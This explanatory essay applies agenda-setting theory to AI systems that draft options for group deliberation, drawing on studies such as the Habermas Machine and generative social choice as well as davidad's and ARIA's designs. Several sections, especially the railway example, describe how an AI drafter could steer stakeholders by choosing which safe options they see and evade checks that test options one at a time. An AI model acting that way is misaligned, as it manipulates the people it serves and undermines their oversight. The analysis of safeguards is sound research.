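Riker thought American history contained important examples of instability and manipulation. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that politicians on the losing side gain by raising new issues that split the winning coalition. His main example was slavery. In his account, opponents of the dominant Democratic coalition kept raising the issue until it split the Democrats, and Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 with about 40% of the popular vote against three other candidates.

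Gerry Mackie re-examined these cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and concluded that Riker had misread people's preferences. He argued that slavery divided Americans because many of them cared deeply about it, and that no clever strategist was needed to make it matter. He also examined Riker's other examples of majority cycles, along with cycles reported by other scholars, and argued that almost none of them held up.

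The voting records are too incomplete to settle this disagreement. Voters in 1860 chose one candidate each, so judging whether another candidate would have beaten Lincoln in a two-way race means guessing how millions of people ranked the rest. Votes in Congress provide more information, but they leave some preferences unclear. Riker and Mackie disagreed about Powell's amendment on segregated schools, for instance, and the votes alone can't show whether the Republicans sincerely supported it.

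Historians can try to infer legislators' motives from speeches, letters and votes on similar bills. But a Republican who backed the amendment in order to kill the bill had good reason to say publicly that he supported civil rights, so his vote and his speech would look the same as a sincere supporter's.

Mackie's criticism is a strong argument against Riker's claim that cycles have been common and important, but a much weaker argument that agenda setters lack power. If the Republicans backed Powell's amendment only to defeat the bill, there was no cycle, but the unamended bill, which was the Condorcet winner, still lost because the House amended it before the final vote.

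## What has been measured of AI systems that draft options

Riker and Mackie could only guess how the voters of 1860 would have ranked all the candidates. Some AI systems for group decisions make similar guesses before anyone votes. They write options that nobody has proposed, predict how each member would rank them, and show the group only those with the best predicted rankings. Researchers have tested whether people like the results and whether AI summaries and recommendations favour some views over others. These tests are less informative about how much power comes with writing the menu.

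### Inside the Habermas Machine

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system that writes a statement for a small group to endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

The group starts with a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member privately writes a short opinion. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a set of candidate statements, for example 32. A second model, the reward model, uses each member's opinion to predict how much she would agree with each candidate. The system converts these predictions into a ranking for each member and combines the rankings with the Schulze method, as if the members had voted. Because that method is independent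 of clones, near-identical statements don't split the vote.

The system can then show the group the winner alone or a few of the top candidates. In the 2024 trial, members ranked several statements, and a second count, this time of real rankings, picked one. Each member wrote a private critique of it. The system used the critiques to produce new statements, which the members also ranked. Finally, they chose between the best revised statement and the earlier winner.

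| Stage | Who controls it in the trial |
|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Researchers |
| Writing opinions and critiques | Members |
| Writing and revising the candidates | First model |
| Deciding which candidates members see | Reward model and simulated count |
| Ranking the candidates shown | Members |
| Deciding when to stop | Researchers, after one round of critiques |

The procedure falls between a closed rule and an open one. Members can ask for changes, but only the model can write the options that go on the ballot. If the simulated election narrows 32 candidates to four, the system has rejected 28 options before any member votes. A compromise like V in the three-voter example may therefore never reach the ballot, either because the first model doesn't write it or because the reward model wrongly predicts that members would dislike it.

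### The 2024 trial

The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the UK, mostly in groups of about five. Both models were specially trained versions of Chinchilla, a language model DeepMind introduced in 2022.

To compare the system with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. Mediators received training and a bonus for each statement that their group preferred. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the system, and they preferred the system's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, though, and members compared only two statements, so a different one might have been better than both.

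Critiques improved the drafts. Members preferred the revised statement to the original in 64% to 68% of cases. To test whether this was only because they had put more work into it, Tessler and colleagues had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. The participants ranked that version's statements higher.

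The discussions also brought opinions closer together. Agreement, measured as the difference between the shares of a group on each side (60 percentage points for a four-to-one split), rose by about eight points on average. In one of the three main sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in a comparison experiment where people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

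A drafter that can bring people together may also be able to steer them towards a position of its own. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues converted the texts into numbers and placed them on a scale from one side of each question to the other. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. By this measure, the critiques gave dissenters more influence over the text. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

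The check matters most for a virtual citizens' assembly that the researchers held in 2023 with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Its groups met separately but all discussed the same nine questions. Support rose from 39% to 51% for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and from 60% to 75% for reducing the prison population. The groups may have moved in the same direction because they found the same arguments convincing, or because the same system wrote all their statements.

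Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far a group's AI-drafted statements leaned to one side and whether its members moved that way. The estimated effect was 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07, which is consistent with no effect but also with one of 0.2. Because the test compares groups, it could not detect a lean that was the same in every group or an option that the system always left out.

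### Later assessments and criticism

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) reported in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election, which members never see, contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly people endorsed the statements.

Tessler and colleagues also acknowledged that the 2024 system avoided exact duplicates but had no mechanism for producing a diverse or representative set of candidates. They suggested that the set should reflect the spread of opinion in the group, while individual candidates try out different compromises. The reward model could also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or whose views were rare in its training data. To address this, they proposed showing members the predictions about them and letting them make corrections.

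The system also assumes that members describe their views honestly. Someone who uses it repeatedly might learn to exaggerate her opinion to shift the statement toward her view, and the 2026 assessment calls for research on how to prevent this.

The same paper discusses how to extend the method to large groups. A thousand residents could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten, with the system looking for common ground at each table, then among each cluster of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every level, which makes the process easier to check. But whoever assigns the seats would gain a new kind of agenda power. If each stage followed its majority, 216 of the 1,000 residents could determine the result by holding six seats at each of six tables in each of six clusters. A system that looks for common ground should be less vulnerable, but nobody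 can tell how much less without testing it.

Critics have questioned the goal as well as the method. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) summarises several objections from 2025. Volpe argued that Habermas never thought deliberation should be steered towards consensus. Palomo Hernández argued that the training data, the target and the counting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. Zaghouani adds that people should be able to find out how the system used their contributions and challenge the result. One proposed check is to remove a member's contribution, generate the statement again and see which clauses change.

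Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, point out that language models in these systems write the statements and also infer the preferences used to choose the winner. Errors in the two tasks can therefore reinforce each other. A system that infers some members' preferences wrongly may fail to write the option they would choose, and then predict that they will be happy with another. Revel and Pénigaud recommend such tools for helping a group understand itself, but not for making binding decisions. Tessler and colleagues likewise describe the outputs as proposals for people to approve, change or reject. This protects members from having a bad statement imposed on them, though being able to reject it helps them less when the default is bad.

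### A guarantee that covers unwritten options

The Habermas Machine looks for one statement that a whole group can accept. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) aims for a short list of statements in which every sufficiently large group would find its own view. It also aims for a mathematical guarantee that covers all possible statements, including those nobody has written.

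The method sends a language model two kinds of query. A *discriminative query* asks the model to predict how highly a given person would rate a given statement. A *generative query* gives the model a set of people and a number, such as 20, and asks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating among those people would be greatest.

If 100 people need a list of five statements, each statement should represent 20 of them. The procedure starts with a query for the best statement for any one group of 20, assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most, and sets them aside. It then repeats these steps with the remaining 80, and continues until everyone has a statement.

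If the model answers every query perfectly, the list satisfies *balanced justified representation*. This means that no 20 people who each rate their assigned statement below 5 can name a statement that they would all rate 5 or higher. The same holds for any other threshold.

Suppose there were such a group of 20, and consider the first member to receive a statement. All 20 were still waiting at that point, so the model could have offered the statement that all of them would have rated at 5 or higher. The model chose the best statement available, so everyone who received the statement it chose, including her, must also have rated it at 5 or higher. This contradicts the assumption that she rated it below 5.

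Smaller groups have no such protection. If 40 people hold one view, 35 a second and 25 a third, the procedure might produce five statements, with two for the first view and one for each of the others. The fifth statement would then be shared by the remaining 15 people with the second view and five with the third, and it may suit neither group.

Unlike a voting rule, Fish and colleagues' guarantee protects a group against the omission of an option. But it assumes that the model always finds the best possible statement, so the group still depends on the drafter.

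The guarantee also depends on how many people's views the model can process at once. In the example with 100 people, Fish and colleagues proved that no procedure can give the guarantee if the model can process only 16 people's views at a time. Somewhat larger limits can still require an impractical number of queries. These proofs use artificial cases in which almost any set of people has a statement that only they like. When preferences have more structure, a random sample is enough, and its size doesn't have to grow with the population.

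### How well the models answer

Fish and colleagues tested how well GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could predict the views of 100 Americans on abortion. Each person answered questions in their own words and rated five statements from 0 to 6. The model then predicted one of the ratings from the person's answers and the other four ratings. Its predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When a person had rated two statements differently, the model put them in the right order 87.4% of the time.

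Prediction errors are more likely to change the result of a simulated election when the group is small. Suppose three of five members prefer one statement, two prefer another, and the model predicts each preference correctly 87.4% of the time, with independent errors. It would then pick the wrong winner about 26% of the time. With 100 members split 60 to 40, the risk falls below 2%. But a larger group doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake about many people.

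The generative query was harder for GPT-4o, which wrote good statements for people who could agree but had trouble identifying those people. Fish and colleagues therefore grouped people with a separate statistical method, so the final list also depends on how that method sorts them.

The system then wrote five statements, and a new sample of 100 Americans evaluated them. After the system matched each person with one statement, 84 said theirs captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated theirs below "well". This is good evidence that people recognised their views in the list, but it does not show whether they would have preferred a different list.

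A follow-up, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), made two changes. The first limits the total length of the list instead of the number of statements, so that views receive space in proportion to their support. If nine people out of ten hold one view, giving the opposite view half the space would be misleading.

The other change was a guarantee that still holds when the model makes mistakes, but weakens as they grow. For example, suppose the model never misjudges a rating by more than one point, its statements always win at least 80% of the support that the best statement of the same length could win, and it makes no other errors. A group that would normally need 20 people to claim a statement now needs 25. Its members have a valid complaint only if they each rate their assigned statement more than two points below the rating they would all give the alternative.

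Boehmer and colleagues proved that no procedure could do much better with a model that makes such errors. But the guarantee depends on the largest error, while the tests measured average errors. With an average error of 0.93 points, some predictions could still be off by three or four.

Boehmer and colleagues built a version called PROSE, which also uses GPT-4o, and tested it on three sets of online drug reviews and one public consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. They compared it with four simpler methods, including asking GPT-4o once for a proportional list, with or without giving it the participants' texts. GPT-4o, prompted differently, then predicted on a scale from 1 to 6 how well each participant's assigned statement represented them.

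| Source of opinions | PROSE | One request, with texts | One request, without texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, even mix of ratings | 3.42 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87 | 3.10 | 2.77 |
| Obesity drug | 3.39 | 2.75 | 3.15 |
| Bowling Green | 3.54 | 3.06 | 2.54 |

PROSE had the highest average every time, including against the two methods not shown. But for the obesity drug, GPT-4o scored higher without the reviews than with them. A model can evidently produce a plausible range of opinions on a familiar subject without any information about this group's views, and a reader of the list might not notice that the information was missing.

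No participants rated these lists. Boehmer and colleagues evaluated them with a separate prompt, so that PROSE's output would not be judged by its own predictions. The new predictions correlated only weakly with those PROSE had used to choose statements, which makes the test more independent but also suggests that at least one set was inaccurate.

### Minority views in summaries

Before a model can write options for a large group, it has to work out what the members think. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarise large numbers of opinions. The models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, two DeepSeek models and eight sizes of Qwen3. Overall scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.550 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.622 for GPT-5-Mini.

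To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on US tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI was changing people's lives. They asked each person whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was about 0.02 on AI and as large as 0.08 on tariffs, more than the difference in overall score between the best and worst models.

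The researchers also used a statistical method to find opinions that were unusual in content, such as one from a person who used AI to help ferment kombucha. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap. Most people who thought they were in a minority did not have unusual opinions, so the two results are largely separate evidence of the same problem.

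A small model trained on 3,600 human evaluations produced these scores. It matched people's judgments much better than general-purpose chatbots did, but the correlation was only about 0.48. Many people who thought they were in a minority also expressed their opinions uncertainly, and a vague opinion may be hard to match with any summary.

A lower coverage score for a smaller group isn't necessarily unfair. A proportional summary should give less space to a view held by 5% of people than to one held by 60%, so a method that checks how fully the summary covers each person's opinion will score the smaller group lower. A low score is more worrying when a drafter works only from the summary, because a view missing from it is unlikely to reach the menu.

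The Habermas Machine gave minorities weight in proportion to their share of the group, but the groups had about five members, so even a lone dissenter made up about 20%. The system also received members' critiques.

### Changing who writes the candidates

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public website where AI agents deliberate for people who are absent. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may propose a statement for the whole group, and ranks everyone's proposals. The Schulze method picks the winner from these rankings. Agents can therefore add options to the ballot, which members of the Habermas Machine's groups could not do.

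Low and colleagues took the opinions from ten of these deliberations and compared ten ways of turning them into a single statement. Two other models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as judges. They estimated how often participants would prefer each statement to one that a model had written in a single attempt, and rated how specific and practical it was from 1 to 5. These are the results for six of the methods, with GPT's score first and Claude's second:

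| Method | Preferred to single attempt | Practicality |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
| Single attempt, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Agents write and rank, Schulze count | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, different count | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model writes 15 varied options, agents rank | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| Agents write from their own users' views, agents rank | 0.20 / 0.37 | 1.8 / 1.5 |

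Changing where the candidates came from or adding an instruction to be specific made a large difference, while changing how the website counted the rankings made little. This fits the theory that control of the options can matter more than the voting rule. The last two methods were designed to produce more varied candidates, but their winners scored worst in the table, so a more diverse menu doesn't necessarily lead to a more representative result.

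But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the menu, because the website's statements and rankings had built up over weeks, while the researchers generated the last two sets for the experiment. The judges also disagreed about the specific statements. GPT thought participants would prefer them 26% of the time, and Claude thought 87%. The exact scores are not very reliable, because there were only ten deliberations and no human judges.

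AI-written contributions to the website could also be very similar. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users began with the same four words. Opinions were more varied when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic. Users could correct what their agents had written, but only eight of 91 revised an opinion, so the right to amend did little in practice to limit the agents' control over the drafts.

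### Priorities that come with the model

A model may also favour some interests before it receives anyone's opinion. After a language model has learned from large amounts of text, developers normally train it further, partly to make it helpful and safe. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) measured how this *post-training* changes the advice a model gives to businesses.

Park tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, before and after post-training. Each version ranked the interests of shareholders, employees, customers, local communities and sustainability in eight business decisions, with 50 runs per decision. Before post-training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of runs and customers first in 8%. After post-training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%.

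Post-training changed which interests the model ranked higher but hardly changed how unequal the ranking was. The model was not neutral before or after post-training, and a company using either version to draft options might not know which interests it favored. These results come from one small model, so other models may favor different interests.

A second experiment tested whether pressure would change the models' recommendations. In one scenario, contamination at a food factory is still within the legal limit but rising. The company can keep producing and monitor the contamination, or stop and find the source. Park counted how often a model that had favoured the cautious or ethical option switched to the other option after reading about shareholder demands, a financial crisis or strong competition.

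| Model | Recommendations reversed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before post-training | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after post-training | 8.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.7% |

The fall from 66.7% to 8.8% exaggerates how much less responsive Llama became, because the main change was in how often it chose the cautious option before pressure was applied. In the scenarios that counted, the earlier version chose that option only 58% of the time before pressure, so a small push could turn it into a minority choice. Under pressure, the figure fell to 43%. The later version chose the cautious option 92% of the time before pressure and 82% under it. Pressure therefore reduced support for the cautious option by 15 percentage points before post-training and 10 afterwards.

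Many people would also want a model to resist some of this pressure, especially when food safety is at stake. The pressure was little more than a brief statement about the company's situation, so a detailed explanation might have changed more recommendations. Park argues that a system that proposes the options can gain real authority even when managers formally make the decision. The experiments support part of that argument by showing that a model can have stable preferences of its own. But Park supplied the options in every case, so the results don't show what the models would have left off a menu.

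### Testing the menu by itself

None of these experiments changed only the menu and then measured what a group of people chose. The 2024 trial came close in some respects because real people ranked AI-written statements, but when it compared two sources of statements, it put both on the same ballot.

In a direct test, researchers could give many groups the same question and have a model write a large pool of candidates for each group. They would randomly assign each group one of two shortlists from its pool, one chosen by the simulated election and the other by a different method, such as a random draw. The number of options and the voting rule would be the same for every group. After the vote, members would rank the whole pool, which would show how often a majority preferred an option left off their shortlist.

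Tessler and colleagues have published their trial data, so other researchers could recount the members' rankings with one statement removed and see how often the winner changes. That would measure the effect of the last cut to the list but not the earlier ones, because the members never saw the candidate statements that the simulated election had rejected.

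## What the results imply when an AI system writes the candidates

Romer and Rosenthal's setter writes one proposal and puts it to a vote. An AI system that drafts options may work in several stages, and an option can drop out at any of them. In December 2022, the software engineer David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, posted *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which describes such a system in enough detail to apply the theory to it. He wanted to use powerful AI to end a period of acute danger from AI, with separate systems for learning about the world, making plans and acting.

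### From goals to a vote

The first two columns below summarise davidad's draft, and the third applies the theory to it.

| Stage | What happens | How an option can drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | An AI system helps human representatives agree which principles and outcomes to negotiate about | Nobody raises the goal behind it |
| Modelling | AI services build a model of the world that people can inspect | The model omits the effect that makes it attractive |
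| Elicitation | AI services help stakeholders express their wishes in the model's terms | A translation error makes it look unwanted |
| Policy search | Training finds policies that do well under various weightings of those wishes | The search never tries the weighting that favours it |
| Bargaining | A solver calculates each policy's value to each stakeholder and picks a Pareto-optimal compromise | Another policy fits the formula better |
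| Review | Stakeholders read reports on the chosen policy and on the status quo, then decide whether to deploy it | Only one policy comes up for a decision |

Making agenda-setting a separate stage lets people observe and debate it, but every stage before the review affects what the stakeholders can choose. The policy search may matter more than the agenda-setting system, because people can discuss a list of principles but can't easily see which policies the search missed.

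For the review, davidad suggests a weighted majority vote, or another procedure that such a majority prefers. Stakeholders then compare one policy with the status quo, much as Oregon's voters did with a school budget. The main difference is that a bargaining formula, rather than an official who wants a bigger budget, picks the proposal.

In March 2024 davidad marked the draft as largely outdated. His plans had become a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. That October, a call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million for work on how such systems should fit into society. Among other things, ARIA asked for ways to explore the *Pareto frontier*, the set of policies that can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another, and to find the bargaining solution in "a reasonable number of iterations".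 That condition is sensible, but it means the search will examine only part of the frontier. ARIA funded six teams.

The programme has since moved £18 million from machine learning to tools for producing and checking mathematical proofs about software and other systems, as set out in its updated thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that early international agreement on davidad's kind of safety checks had become less likely. ARIA is now putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. The thesis still includes research on bargaining between stakeholders whose preferences are only partly known, but the full pipeline remains a design. The theorems can show where the pipeline might go wrong, but not how often it would.

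### Three sound options and a poor choice

Suppose an AI system will run a railway line, and three stakeholders must choose how intensively to run it, on a scale from 0 to 100. A higher setting means more trains and a thinner safety margin, but every setting meets the legal safety limit. The stakeholders' ideal points are 30, 50 and 100, and each prefers settings closer to her own. If they reject every proposal, the setting stays at 10.

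The AI drafter offers 75, 80 and 85, each with a proof that it meets the limit. The table shows the distance from each option to each ideal point, and also includes a setting of 50, which is not on the menu.

| Ideal point | Default of 10 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 20 |
| 50 | 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 0 |
| 100 | 90 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 50 |

All three options are safe and Pareto-optimal, and a majority prefers each to the default. The stakeholders at 30 and 50 both prefer 75 to the other two, so 75 wins. If the menu had included the whole frontier, 50 would have won, because it beats every other setting.

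The checks miss this because they test each option separately. Every setting from 30 to just below 90 would pass, so the drafter can choose any of them. To get as many trains as possible, the drafter could have offered only a setting just below 90. Offering 75 as well means fewer trains but a lower risk of rejection, since 75 beats the default as long as the middle stakeholder's ideal point is above 42.5.

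A bargaining solver would protect the stakeholder at 30 much better than a majority vote does. One common formula, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the option with the highest product of everyone's gains over the default. On the full frontier, it picks a setting of about 37. None of the three options on the menu gives that stakeholder any gain, so a solver limited to them would find no bargain. If the search also supplied 49, the solver would pick it. A drafter who controlled the search could therefore still move the result from 37 to 49, but not to 75.

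A similar problem affects methods that look for unanimous agreement. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) studies an algorithm that asks stakeholders yes-or-no questions about a menu of AI deployments. It tries to find an option, or a random mix of options, that everyone accepts, or to certify that none exists. For a menu of 75, 80 and 85, it would correctly certify that none exists, even though all three stakeholders would accept 45. A reader who thought the certificate covered the whole frontier would wrongly conclude that the stakeholders could not agree.

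### Which assumptions still hold

The theorems assume a setter who wants something. It is unclear whether a language model wants anything, but the railway result doesn't depend on the answer. The drafter might be trying to get more trains, or it might have learned from timetables that rarely included slow ones. Its owner may also have limited what it can offer. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) leaves the company that controls an AI system out of its set of stakeholders, and notes that the system's task often imposes hard constraints that stakeholders may not fully know about. A constraint of "at least 75" would produce this menu even if nobody intended to mislead.

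Results about how a setter responds to the default do assume that the setter has a goal. A setter who wants as many trains as possible proposes 90 when the default is 10, and 100 when it is 0. A drafter with a fixed tilt towards 75 proposes 75 in both cases. When the default is 40, the strategic setter proposes only 60, while the tilted drafter still proposes 75 and loses. A tilt is therefore less dangerous than a strategic setter when the default is bad. But if one model drafts for thousands of groups, its tilt pushes them all the same way, whereas the aims of thousands of human chairs might partly cancel out.

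The theorems assume that the setter knows everyone's preferences. An AI drafter can come closer to this than most human setters, because stakeholders tell it what they want so that it can write good options. The drafter can use this information to find a fair compromise, but also to work out how far it could move from one without losing the vote. Kartik and colleagues showed that a proposer who is unsure what voters want has a reason to offer a wider menu. That reason weakens as the AI gets better at predicting their preferences.

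Stakeholders can respond by hiding what they want. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) analyses how people might strategically choose what to reveal to AI systems that represent them. Suppose the stakeholder at 50 claims that her ideal point is 20. A strategic drafter then believes that the median is 30, calculates that nothing above 50 will pass, and proposes 50, which is what she wants. But if the drafter honestly proposes the median, her lie moves the proposal from 50 to 30. Whether she should tell the truth therefore depends on how far she trusts the drafter.

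The laboratory evidence may apply less well to AI drafters. Student proposers had to offer more than theory predicted because other students refused small gains, sometimes out of spite. People may feel less need to punish a computer program, so an AI drafter could get closer to the theoretical limit than the student proposers did.

A drafter can have a monopoly even when the rules let anyone make a proposal. To propose 50, a stakeholder would need a working control policy for the railway and a proof that it is safe. If only the drafter's owner has the software and computing power to produce these, the right to propose is little use to anyone else. The decision to make the tools in ARIA's programme open-source by default might help outsiders write or check rival policies.

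The default may be especially weak in the situation davidad had in mind. If stakeholders believe the world's present course is dangerous, they have reason to accept a policy far from the one they want. The system may also help produce the reports from which they learn about that course. If a report persuades the stakeholder at 50 that the railway will fall to 0 without a new policy, she will accept anything up to 100 instead of 90. Ammann gives the example of a safety requirement that limits the probability of harm relative to a "do-nothing counterfactual". Such a requirement is easier to meet when doing nothing is dangerous, and it doesn't test whether stakeholders would have preferred another safe policy.

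Additional rounds of voting take an AI drafter very little effort, so their number depends mostly on people's patience. Real-time agenda control also requires planning, which a merely biased drafter won't do. But if such a drafter always offers the most extreme version that members will accept, it could still lead sincere voters away from the centre step by step, as McKelvey's setter did. In davidad's system, having too few votes may be a more serious problem than having too many, because he suggests that a deployed policy might run for decades, and stakeholders then can't count on another vote to correct a mistake soon.

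The number of goals affects which theorems apply. A frontier between two goals, such as safety and throughput, is a line, where the median voter theorem applies if preferences are single-peaked, and extra rounds don't help the drafter. A frontier between three goals is a surface, where there is usually no unbeatable policy. A frontier between four goals has three dimensions, and Ali and colleagues found that with that many dimensions, a setter with enough rounds can nearly always get close to her favourite policy. Their result treats the options as points in ordinary space, so it is only a guide for a curved frontier.

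A solver that considers only Pareto-optimal policies rules out one of McKelvey's more alarming results, an outcome that every member likes less than the starting point. But it has to test for Pareto optimality using the stakeholders' own preferences, not just safety and throughput. A setting of 20 is on the frontier between safety and throughput, but all three railway stakeholders prefer 30.

### What each safeguard removes

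The railway example gives a rough comparison of possible safeguards. Suppose the drafter wants as many trains as possible, knows everyone's ideal point, and wins any ties.

| Change to the procedure | Highest setting the drafter can get |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| The default rises from 10 to 40 | 60 |
| Every stakeholder must consent | 50 |
| Any stakeholder may add an option | 50 |
| A rival drafter adds 70 | 70 |
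| The menu has an option within 5 of every setting from 30 to 100 | 55 |
| The stakeholders vote only once | 90 |
| Someone else chooses the order of votes | 90 |

A better default weakens the drafter's threat, but it can also block useful changes. With a default of 40, every option on the menu of 75, 80 and 85 would fail. If stakeholders later came to want a setting of 30, a drafter with a monopoly could decline to offer it. Someone would also have to pay for a fallback system that is safe and ready to run, which may be expensive if the railway hardly ever uses it.

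Requiring unanimous consent protects the stakeholder at 30, but it gives everyone a veto. If her ideal point were 10, she would already have what she wanted and could block any change.

Open amendment removes the monopoly completely if stakeholders can use it. A practical version would let each stakeholder choose a weighting of safety and throughput, and require the system to return the best policy it can find for that weighting. The system would have to run more searches, but checking the results should take less work, since Ammann expects some kinds of proof to be far easier to check than to find. With three or more goals, amendments may also cycle. Stakeholders would also have to make the effort to propose amendments, and few of the users whom Low and colleagues studied ever corrected their agents.

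Using rival drafters takes less effort from stakeholders. Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* recommends that AI systems produce varied proposals, that independent critics help people choose between them, and that other systems carry out the chosen ones. In the railway example, though, a rival helps only as much as its proposal differs from the drafter's, so ten rivals that never propose anything below 70 leave the result at 70.

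AI models may well have similar tilts. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 100 open-ended prompts. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical. Low and colleagues found a similar pattern in political opinions. Opinions from agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, were as alike as those from the website's own agents. Average similarity was about 0.75 for both groups, compared with 0.65 when an agent interviewed its user on the topic first.

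But high similarity scores don't necessarily mean models have the same ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of answers with different ideas still scored above 0.8, because they answered the same prompt. The answers that Jiang and colleagues compared scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared prompt doesn't explain all of the similarity. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of metaphors about time compared it to a river, but the models also made many rarer comparisons. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

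This suggests that a drafter should write many candidates before making a shortlist. About 2.3% of the metaphors compared time to a candle. Five answers chosen at random would miss the candle 89% of the time, while 100 would miss it 10% of the time. This result may not carry over to policies, and the group still needs a shortlisting method that doesn't discard the rare candidates. But writing more drafts may be a cheaper way to get variety than using a second company's model.

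A coverage test checks the menu as a whole. Seven options, at 35, 45 and so on up to 95, put an option within 5 points of every setting from 30 to 100. The number of options needed rises quickly with the number of goals. The same spacing takes 49 options in two dimensions and 343 in three. A drafter could pass the test with bad versions of the options it dislikes, such as a setting of 45 that comes with a two-year delay. The Pareto test would detect this only if the search had also found 45 without the delay.

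Limiting the number of rounds prevents a drafter from moving a group step by step, but it doesn't help against a single bad menu. It also takes away a chance to improve the options, as members' critiques did in the Habermas Machine trial. If the group allows several rounds with a known end, a drafter that plans ahead can exploit the deadline. The group could instead require the drafter to announce all the proposals before the first vote. Under the amendment procedure, this restores the protection that far-sighted voters get from a fixed agenda, but the drafter can no longer learn from each vote.

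Separating the drafter from whoever schedules the votes helps when there is a majority cycle. The railway menu has no cycle, since 75 beats both other options and so wins in any order. Separation also adds delay and may be less complete than it looks. Drexler points out that his model separates roles rather than systems, and that large models could fill any or all of those roles. If one model both writes the options and arranges the votes, its tilt can affect both.

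### When everyone can draft

AI may also weaken agenda power by making proposals easier to write. Writing a bill or a detailed plan used to take staff and expertise, which helped committees and officials keep their monopoly on proposals. If every stakeholder has an AI system that can write a competent proposal, someone will probably put forward the option that a setter would rather leave out. When the options lie on a single line, one proposal at the median is enough to counter the setter's power. In the tests by Low and colleagues, the website where people's agents wrote the candidates also did well.

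Lazar and Manuali (2024) note in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* that language models can write new options that more people may endorse than any on an existing list. They still want to keep these models well away from formal democratic decisions and use them to strengthen public debate instead. That would let people develop rival proposals before an official menu exists.

If proposing takes no effort, a group may need a rule to stop everyone from doing it. In *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach 2025), members must give up their vote in order to propose. A lone proposal takes effect automatically. If several members propose, a random draw picks two of the proposals, and the members who did not propose vote on them. In the railway example, the stakeholder at 50 can propose 50 while the others keep their votes. If the stakeholder at 30 proposed her ideal point too, the only voter left would be the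 one at 100, who prefers 50 to 30. If the stakeholder at 100 proposed something higher, the one at 30 would vote for 50. Neither gains by proposing, so the group gets 50 without a setter.

The procedure is less reliable with an even number of members. Gersbach gives an example with ideal points of −4, −3, 3 and 4. If the two outer members propose their own ideal points, the inner two split their votes and a coin toss picks one of the extremes. None of the four can do better by changing only their own choice. He proposes adding an artificial voter whenever the number of members is even, and holding a series of elimination votes if there are many proposals. The results cover choices along a single line where everyone knows the members' ideal points.

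Making proposals easier to draft doesn't give people more time to read them. If 1,000 stakeholders each submit a proposal and each can rank only ten, someone has to leave out 990. Control then passes from the drafter to whoever makes the shortlist, which could be another AI system. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that people can have many options and still lack a meaningful choice, because AI has already influenced which futures look realistic. Ji mainly discusses decisions such as choosing a career and offers no measurements, but a long list of similar railway settings would limit meaningful choice in much the same way.

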